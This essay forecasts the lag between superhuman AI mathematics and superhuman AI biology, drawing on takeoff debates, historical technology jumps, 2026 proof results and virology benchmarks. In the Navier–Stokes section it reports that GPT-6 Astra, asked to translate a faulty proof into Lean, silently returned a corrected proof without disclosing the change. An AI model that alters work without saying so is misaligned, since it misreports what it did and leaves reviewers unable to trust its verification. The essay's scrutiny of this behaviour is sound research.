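An AI that surpasses the best mathematicians would not necessarily surpass everyone else soon afterwards. Many people expect it to because they think of mathematics as the summit of human intellect, but that ranking reflects what humans find hard. Human brains evolved to see, move and live in groups, not to prove theorems. People may find mathematics hard simply because their brains are badly suited to it, in which case even the best mathematicians set a fairly low standard for a machine to beat. The same thing happened with chess. Playing at the highest level takes rare talent, yet a computer beat the world champion in 1997, when machines still struggled to recognise everyday objects in photographs.

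Ngo extended the argument to science. He said that evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, which suggests that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at things people did evolve to do. The same applies to biology, because evolution did not select people for skills such as choosing a good control group. If the best biologists are also easy to surpass, AI might overtake both them and the best mathematicians within a few years.

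The low-bar argument gives the opposite result for physical work. A technician who handles delicate samples, or notices an oily film in a dish, relies on vision and touch, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, so the bar for machines may be very high. The argument therefore supports a short lag for analysing data and choosing experiments, but a long one for wet-lab results that a machine has to produce without human hands. It also does not refute the checking argument.

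It also weakens Yudkowsky's point about handaxes. People use their general reasoning to prove theorems because they evolved nothing more suitable. A machine that practises on proofs from the start can develop its own methods, which may be useless for anything else. So how people do mathematics is weak evidence about what a machine must know to do it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Part of the lag is the time AI researchers need to try new training methods, collect data and build larger models. Much of this work happens on computers and gives quick, numerical results, so it suits reinforcement learning better than biology does. If AI learns to do this work, superhuman biology should arrive sooner, along with everything else that depends on better AI.

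Suppose that when AI overtakes the best mathematicians, superhuman biology is still six years of research away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace from that moment, the lag is three years. If the pace starts at the old rate and doubles every year, then *t* years produce (2<sup>*t*</sup> − 1) / ln 2 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Setting this equal to 6 gives a lag of about 2.4 years. Now suppose two of the six years are spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up. Doubling the pace of everything else gives a lag of 2 + 4/2 = 4 years, and no amount of AI research could bring it below two years.

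In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These findings are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at the old speed, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, at least half of the work would have to become instantaneous. The calculation is rough, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, and Claude presumably helps with research it does not lead. The rapid rise in Claude's share since February suggests the acceleration could become much larger. But people probably started with the tasks that were easiest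 to hand over, so the share may rise more slowly from here.

### Two reasons to expect a longer wait

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued in 2026 that automated research will mostly produce more of what current methods already produce. Ruthenis lists four sources of progress. Larger models are better at almost everything, but developers cannot scale them up much faster. Better algorithms have contributed less than people think. Better data comes from skilled people, who can supply only a limited amount. The fourth source, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, can make a model far better than humans, but only at tasks that are easy to check. Ruthenis thinks that the resulting skill does not transfer to other fields and that the training may even damage some general abilities.

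On this view, AI can become extraordinarily good at proofs, hacking and routine AI research, and perhaps at some parts of biology, while remaining poor at work that needs new concepts. Ruthenis's main evidence comes from mathematics. AI systems have produced some very large results, but in Ruthenis's judgement all of them, even the most celebrated claims of 2026, combine known pieces by known methods and give mathematicians no new way of thinking. Ruthenis argues that because new ideas can be small, models able to produce them should have produced some small ones before the huge, laborious constructions.

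That argument is clever, but it depends on being able to tell a new idea from a skilful combination of old ones, and Ruthenis doubts that this is quite the right distinction. Ruthenis also admits that models that learned to produce new concepts in mathematics might be able to do so in every field, and might even invent better kinds of AI. As a test, one commenter proposed removing everything about general relativity from a model's training data, giving the model one textbook on the subject, and asking it to do research that a competent graduate student could do. The commenter expected it to fail. Another commenter also believed that language models lack something important, but found it hard to turn the belief into predictions, and suspected that any limits on mathematics or hacking predicted in 2021 would look wrong by now.

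Even if Ruthenis is right, the effect on the lag depends on how much new thinking biology requires. An AI using only familiar methods could surpass the best biologists at analysing gene sequences. Amodei's example of CRISPR suggests that some important discoveries come from connecting things biologists already know. Ruthenis's argument applies more strongly to choosing experiments, which sometimes requires a new way of seeing a problem.

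Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He writes that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI to do so. Byrnes believes that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers make up for its absence with vast amounts of computing and engineering. He offers the human brain as proof that the core exists. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control also improves rapidly within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain.

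Byrnes's version of the common-core argument leads to a different forecast. Yudkowsky's version suggests that very deep skill at mathematics would bring skill at other things. Byrnes thinks that today's models can gain impressive skills without the core, so their success in mathematics is little evidence of when biology will follow. But he expects the remaining gaps to close very fast once somebody finds the core. He guesses that getting from a system that looks barely relevant to one that is superintelligent would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and that the system could train on something like the graphics chip of a single gaming computer. He estimates, with little confidence, that such AI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years".

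Byrnes doesn't defend his claim about language models in that essay, and readers who reject it have little reason to accept the rest. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier are rare in profitable technologies. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. They show that such breakthroughs can happen, but how often they happen matters more.

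### How often technologies jump

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, by which the new result came early. For a trend that rises in a straight line,

*D* = (*y*<sub>new</sub> − *y*<sub>old</sub>) / *r* − (*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>old</sub>)

where *D* is the size of the jump, *y* is the measure of progress, *t* is the date and *r* is the earlier rate of progress per year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, gives an example. A technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If progress is exponential, the same calculation works with the logarithm of *y*.

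AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have jumped, found historical data on them and measured every departure from the trend. It called jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate "moderate" and bigger ones "large". It also judged a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Across 38 trends, it found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Twenty of the trends had at least one such jump, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large and robust jumps.

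Two of the clearest cases are nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. But some famous breakthroughs did not cause large jumps. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. The ratings of the best chess programs also never jumped by that much between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current era of AI, was less than ten years ahead of its trend too, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results from which to draw that trend.

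The researchers deliberately chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so they describe the frequency of jumps they found as a loose upper bound for similar trends. They also expect many small errors in the data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the same project, says it would be surprising if corrections added or removed more than three of the large, robust jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate LessWrong post, estimates that about four of the 50 technologies on its list would show a large and robust jump, and says even this may be too high.

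Jumps of a century are therefore rare, but a much smaller one would matter here. If the lag would otherwise last five years, a three-year jump would remove more than half of it, and AI Impacts would not have counted that jump. The survey is good evidence against expecting AI to leap a century ahead, but it provides very little evidence about leaps of two or three years, which would be very large given how much AI now changes in a year.

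A lasting change in speed can also matter more than the jump. In 1987, a new superconducting material raised the record temperature for superconductors by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. After that, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If an AI breakthrough had a similar effect on speed, the remaining lag would shrink to about a fourteenth of its length, apart from any time spent waiting for experiments.

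### Gradual progress or a sudden transition

Forecasters who agree on the history still disagree about AI. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an entry in a Berkeley competition for summaries of AI safety research, presents Paul Christiano as the leading gradualist and Yudkowsky as the leading "catastrophist". Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expects something more like a phase transition, as when water boils, around when AI reaches human level.

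Part of Christiano's argument is that when many people are already working hard to improve something valuable, they tend to find the small improvements before anyone can find a huge one. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that fast progress in computer Go had been possible because people had previously invested extremely little in it. By this reasoning, a jump in mathematics was more plausible when few people worked on AI theorem provers than it is now that developers have put more money into reasoning.

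Yudkowsky thinks that complicated systems usually contain thresholds as well as smooth trends, and that people overlook the thresholds when they don't know the details. Human history had at least one, when our ancestors acquired language or culture, and he expects the history of AI to have some too. Ngo replied that people will make AI's thresholds less abrupt by doing whatever the AI cannot yet do. Early humans had no such help, because there was no other intelligent species to teach them culture gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that evolution does not seem to have been optimising for the things humans excel at. Our sudden success at science is therefore weak evidence about a technology that many people are deliberately trying to improve.

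The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at graphs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. The word "slow" is also confusing. Christiano has written that a slow takeoff, in which AI passes gradually from human level to far beyond it, means that AI has a larger impact sooner, because so much happens before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to be further from today.

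### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a prediction they disagreed on, which Christiano wrote up the following year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

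Neither man thought gold was likely, so the result could only moderately favour one view. Christiano measured the credit in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the outcome. Yudkowsky would gain log<sub>2</sub>(16/8) = 1 bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log<sub>2</sub>(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

OpenAI's model solved five problems in July 2025, just enough for gold, and an experimental Google model solved the same five. A comment under Christiano's post says that a prediction market on the question later resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. He had said in advance that this outcome might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

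Christiano had also explained why the bet was a poor test of whether progress is continuous. He had never worked on theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the field had historically attracted little investment, so his usual argument for smooth progress barely applied. Progress was not especially abrupt either, with a silver-medal performance in 2024 and gold in 2025. AI succeeded sooner than he expected, but that is only weak evidence against his view that progress is smooth.

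*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives further reasons for caution. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad had included five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest and one rated 40 from the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 contest therefore had no problems in the range that might have revealed a new ability.

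When Christiano announced the bet, a commenter who was a former silver medallist raised this risk, saying that a specialised program might have solved the five easiest problems of 2015 without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano agreed that luck mattered a lot and that four contests gave an AI four chances at an easy year.

Epoch AI does credit the 2025 models with an advance in reliability. Allowed only one submission per problem, they produced five complete proofs without a logical gap. The proofs were in ordinary language, so they had to meet standards that only people could apply. This is modest evidence for a shorter lag, since much of biology also relies on expert judgement. But biologists' criteria for whether an experiment is worth doing are less precise than mathematicians' criteria for a valid proof.

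### When steady improvement looks sudden

Scoring can make progress appear to jump. Suppose a solution has *k* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *q*, and errors are independent. If a single error spoils the answer, the model succeeds with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success with 10 steps | Success with 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
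| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on 30-step problems rises from 4% to 74%. Someone who saw only the success rates on 30-step problems might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to reason, when it had only started making fewer errors per step.

Medals add another cut-off. If a contestant needs five of six problems for gold and has the same independent chance *p* of solving each, the probability of gold is 6*p*<sup>5</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>6</sup>. That is 11% when *p* is 0.5 and 89% when *p* is 0.9. Partial credit shows more gradual progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model available before the 2025 contest, would not have appeared on a list of medallists, but Epoch AI notes that it fully solved one of the contest's problems in the best of four attempts and came fairly close on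 two others.

Some of these jumps are real, however. One bad step invalidates a proof, and one mistake in thirty steps can ruin an experiment. Anyone who needs the whole job done will therefore see a rapid change in what AI can do for them, even if each underlying skill improves steadily. Yudkowsky similarly describes science as a mixture of shallow, medium and occasionally very deep steps that produces nothing until all the pieces are available. Ngo's point about people filling the gaps also applies here. If a biologist takes over the 20 hardest steps of a 30-step task, a model that is 90% accurate on each remaining step succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 4% if it did all 30 steps at that accuracy. Collaboration should make progress look smoother than full automation does, and early success in biology will probably come from teams of people and AI.

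### What a jump would do to the lag

The effect of a jump depends on when it happens and which fields it reaches. In the invented timelines used earlier, AI overtakes the best mathematicians in 2027 and the best wet-lab biologists in 2032. The table below starts from those dates and gives the size of each jump in years of progress at the rate before the jump.

| Jump | Mathematics | Biology | Lag |
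|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| One year, in mathematics only, in 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| One year, in every field, in 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 5 years |
| Three years, in every field, in 2028 | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Six years, in every field, in 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | None |

A breakthrough confined to mathematics lengthens the lag between superhuman mathematics and superhuman biology. A general jump in AI capability shortens the lag most reliably if it comes after AI has surpassed mathematicians. If it comes earlier, it brings both dates forward, and it shortens the lag only if it takes AI beyond the level needed to surpass mathematicians.

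The last row is much easier to believe for data analysis than for wet-lab results, because a jump in reasoning would not fill the gaps in biological data. Even Yudkowsky, who is more open to sudden progress than most people, told Ngo that developers who are short of data cannot train another AI to generate more, because they lack the data to train that one too.

Byrnes's forecast implies a different pattern, in which language models might overtake the best mathematicians and then improve only slowly at biology for years, until a new kind of AI closes the gap with very little further research.

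## How far AI has come in mathematics

Every estimate of the lag needs a starting date, which is when AI overtook the best mathematicians. AI may have done so in 2026 at proving stated claims. AI systems now answer nearly every exam-style question that experts set them, and since May they have settled several claims that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. There is much less evidence that they can choose good questions or build new theories.

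### Questions with known answers

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of expert-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the result in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

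The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so errors may have held down the early scores, but they cannot explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on any of them, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved 5/58, or about 9%, of the sound ones, still far below 97.6%.

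The human baseline comes from the easier tiers. In 2025 Epoch AI brought about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts to MIT and gave them, in eight teams, four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the questions were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time, solved 22%. Because the competition had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark of 300, Epoch AI adjusted for difficulty and estimated the human baseline at between 30% and 50%. It was unsure about the adjustment, since the same correction would have predicted 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark.

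The teams were also short of time and expertise. No team had a specialist in each of the four advanced subjects, and a topologist given a month for one topology question would surely do better than a mixed team in an afternoon. GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly faster and broader than any such team, but that is a weaker achievement than beating the best specialist in each subject working at their own pace.

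### Research questions with unpublished answers

First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished work, comes closer to real research because it asks for proofs. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and counts of the correct solutions differ. Liu put the number at five or six. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an estimate of six to eight from Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. Some attempts, including those in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), came from models that the public could not use, so part of the disagreement may be about which systems to count.

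The second round was stricter. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the work of four AI systems, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Some solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions and others failed. In one case the AI took a different route from the human authors and impressed the referees. By October the best result was nine out of ten, according to the Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*

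Ten problems make a small test, and they change from round to round. If a system had a 70% chance of solving each problem, independently, its chance of solving nine or more would be

10 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 15%

The improvement between June and October could therefore be partly luck. But a system with a 50% chance on each problem would solve nine or more only about 1% of the time, so the best systems can probably now solve well over half of problems of this kind.

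A perfect score would only match the people who set the questions, because they had solved all ten. But the AI systems have to work across ten specialities, which hardly any mathematician could do. They are less good at explaining their proofs. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that an AI proof is right.

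### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is a better test of whether AI can surpass people, since every mathematician who has tried it has failed. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the problems are written in Lean, and an AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

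A model that can answer almost every Tier 4 question failed on 66 of the 68 open problems in the Erdős set. The gap makes sense because someone had already solved each Tier 4 problem before it went into the benchmark, while the Erdős set contains only problems that people have failed to solve. Solving two of these is impressive, but a 3% success rate is far from being able to settle any well-posed question on demand.

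OpenAI's most famous Erdős result came from a different, unreleased model. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 the model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured were possible. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Johnson that the model was general-purpose, had no special training for mathematics, and worked without human input. Noga Alon of Princeton called the solution "spectacular", and Litt wrote that it was the first result by an autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself.

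In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It said each advance resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The missing citations also affect how to measure AI's ability, because a proof that relies on a recent human idea is less original than it first seems.

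### The Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction), and *f* any outside force, such as gravity. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

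The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. According to statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. According to C and D, a flow can break down even if the outside force is smooth. One statement in each pair is about infinite space, and the other is about space that repeats like wallpaper. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

If the Navier–Stokes equations include an outside force, a mathematician can choose any flow and calculate the force it would need. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speed grows without limit while that force stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The largest terms in the equations cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. The prize rules allow an outside force, but the Hindustan Times reports that some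 mathematicians think this version sidesteps the question most of them had in mind, which is what a fluid does when nothing pushes it.

OpenAI's staff steered the work without supplying the mathematics. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved others onto Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found its proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI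 Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but their method needed a force that was not smooth, so it did not meet the prize conditions. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. Still, the missing step was hard enough that the two had not found it themselves.

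The proof exists both as a paper in ordinary language and as a Lean program. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and shows that they do not match. At one step the ordinary-language version claims to control *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. At another step the Lean program proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers also tested a much simpler case by asking GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression wrongly. The model returned a correct proof without mentioning the change, so the success of the Lean version did not show whether the original proof was correct.

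Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean program solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough for judging what AI can do, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper will have to check it in the usual way.

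### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. This is broader evidence than a single success, which could come from an unusually suitable problem and an unusually large budget. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so most took far less than the Navier–Stokes result.

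OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and citations. Those 17 are only 2.4% of the 722 papers, but the true error rate is probably higher. A company representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

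Significance is harder to check than correctness. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If the rest of the collection were similar, it would contain about 170 results that a specialist would care about. This estimate is very rough because one person's view of one field may not apply to others, but even a fraction of that number would be extraordinary for a single release.

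One of the October manuscripts claimed that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, and it also proves this weaker claim, because the hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The November proof does not show that the October manuscript's own argument was sound.

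### Where the largest claims stood at the end of the year

By late November 2026, AI companies or their employees had claimed progress on three of the Millennium Prize Problems. The evidence differed for each claim.

| Claim | Announced | Lean proof | Standing in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluid can break down under a smooth force | 8 September | Yes | The written proof and Lean proof differ |
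| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Yes, about 1 million lines | A committee convened by OpenAI accepts it, but the written proof is still private |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Yes, about 17 million lines | The Lean community certifies it |
| A fluid can break down with no outside force | 20 November | Relies on an unreleased numerical certificate | Nobody outside the team has checked it |

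The strongest evidence is for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the Lean code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and several separate proof checkers accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the result. The main remaining risk with any Lean proof is that it proves the wrong statement, but number theorists had already vetted this statement.

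The Yang–Mills result is narrower. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the prize problem requires proving that the theory makes mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's model dealt only with the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists on the committee checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished such a proof by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap, where AI has no comparable work to build on, is "pretty far off".

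Witten's remark suggests that these systems are currently best at carrying out an enormous amount of difficult work using an approach that somebody has already found. If people could not finish that work, AI has still surpassed them at the stated problem, but this is weaker evidence that it can find such approaches itself.

Official recognition of the 2026 results will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute considers awarding a prize only when a solution has been in a qualifying publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. None of the 2026 results could have met those conditions by December, so the lack of a prize is no evidence against them. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

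### Why some mathematicians doubt that AI has surpassed them

In January 2026 Litt gave Epoch AI several reasons to expect AI's mathematical ability to remain jagged, meaning uneven across tasks that people find similarly hard. Models then were good at proving inequalities, where they could test ideas by writing code. In algebraic geometry, he thought they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. They also could not complete any task that would take a person six months and had not solved problems that needed real creativity.

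He also pointed out that the few leading models tend to solve the same problems, whereas people think in very different ways. Litt proves theorems that mathematicians he considers much better than himself have not proved. On this view, a model could beat each mathematician at most things and still be unable to replace them as a group.

Some of Litt's assessment is now out of date. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, which he had named as a weak area, and the Navier–Stokes agents together did far more than six months of work. He had allowed for such surprises, saying that a new technique might just be a hundred known things put together and that time might be the main ingredient. But his point about unevenness still fits a model that scores 97.6% on one set of hard problems and 3% on another.

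His doubts about creativity are harder to settle, because people made many of the important choices behind the 2026 results. OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems that led to the October manuscripts. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what AI can do alone.

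Williams told Johnson that mathematicians have to decide which questions are interesting as well as try to prove conjectures. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, she said, but the answer would probably not be worth having. Bubeck, whose employer has an interest in praising its models, agreed that the models lack a broader agenda and do not understand why they are working on a problem, though neither he nor Williams gave a measurement.

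*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) argues that a good proof usually gives readers some insight into why a result is true and which steps matter most, so they can apply the ideas elsewhere. The large AI proofs have offered little of this insight so far. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and the Fields medallist James Maynard said it had been hard to gain any human understanding from the fluid proof.

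A proof that people cannot yet follow may still contain new ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation of the methods behind the Riemann proof, and he or others may find a concept in the proof that changes number theory. Until someone does, its 17 million lines are poor evidence of theory building. Alignment researchers who hope to use AI as a theorem prover would face the same limitation. They could learn from an unreadable proof whether a definition has some property, but it would not help them think of a better definition.

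Mathematicians seem to use AI mainly as an assistant. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures predate the largest results and depend on what authors choose to disclose.

### Which levels AI has passed

The Tier 4 results show that AI has almost certainly passed the level of contests and other questions with short, known answers, at least under practical time limits.

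Whether AI is superhuman at stated research problems depends on how strict the standard is. A strict standard would require AI to beat the best specialist on most such problems in most fields. Nobody has shown that it can, and GPT-6 Astra's two successes out of 68 suggest that released models cannot do so on a modest budget. A looser standard would require AI to settle famous claims that the best specialists had tried and failed to settle, and AI met it between May and November 2026. The looser standard is closer to how people judge mathematicians, who become famous for the theorems they prove rather than for their success rate. But the systems that met it were the best unreleased ones, with expert guidance in some cases and millions of dollars of computing in at least one.

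Nobody has shown that AI can choose important questions or build theories better than the best mathematicians, partly because no standard test covers that work. On present evidence, the lag between superhuman mathematics and superhuman biology can be counted from 2026 only if "superhuman mathematics" means proving stated claims. Even then, a stricter standard would put the starting date later.

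## How AI scores on biology tests done at a computer

AI outperformed the typical virologist on one kind of biology question before it could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first model to beat the median expert to February 2024, seventeen months before the Olympiad results of July 2025. But on other biology tests that need no physical work, the best models of late 2026 still score poorly, especially when they have to decide which experiment to run next.

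### Troubleshooting in virology

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model could advise someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what the problem is or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

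To get a human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions on the methods they said they knew best. The virologists could also use the internet, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They averaged 22.1%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. That comparison favoured the virologists, because all their questions came from their own specialities.

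Strict marking partly explains why the specialists scored only 22.1%. In the format that SecureBio recommends, the test-taker sees between four and ten statements and must select all the correct ones and no others, with no partial credit. Small error rates add up, as they do in solutions with many steps. With seven statements per question and independent errors, o3 could have doubled the virologists' score by judging about 89% of statements correctly instead of 81%. That is still a large advantage, but less dramatic than the difference in overall scores.

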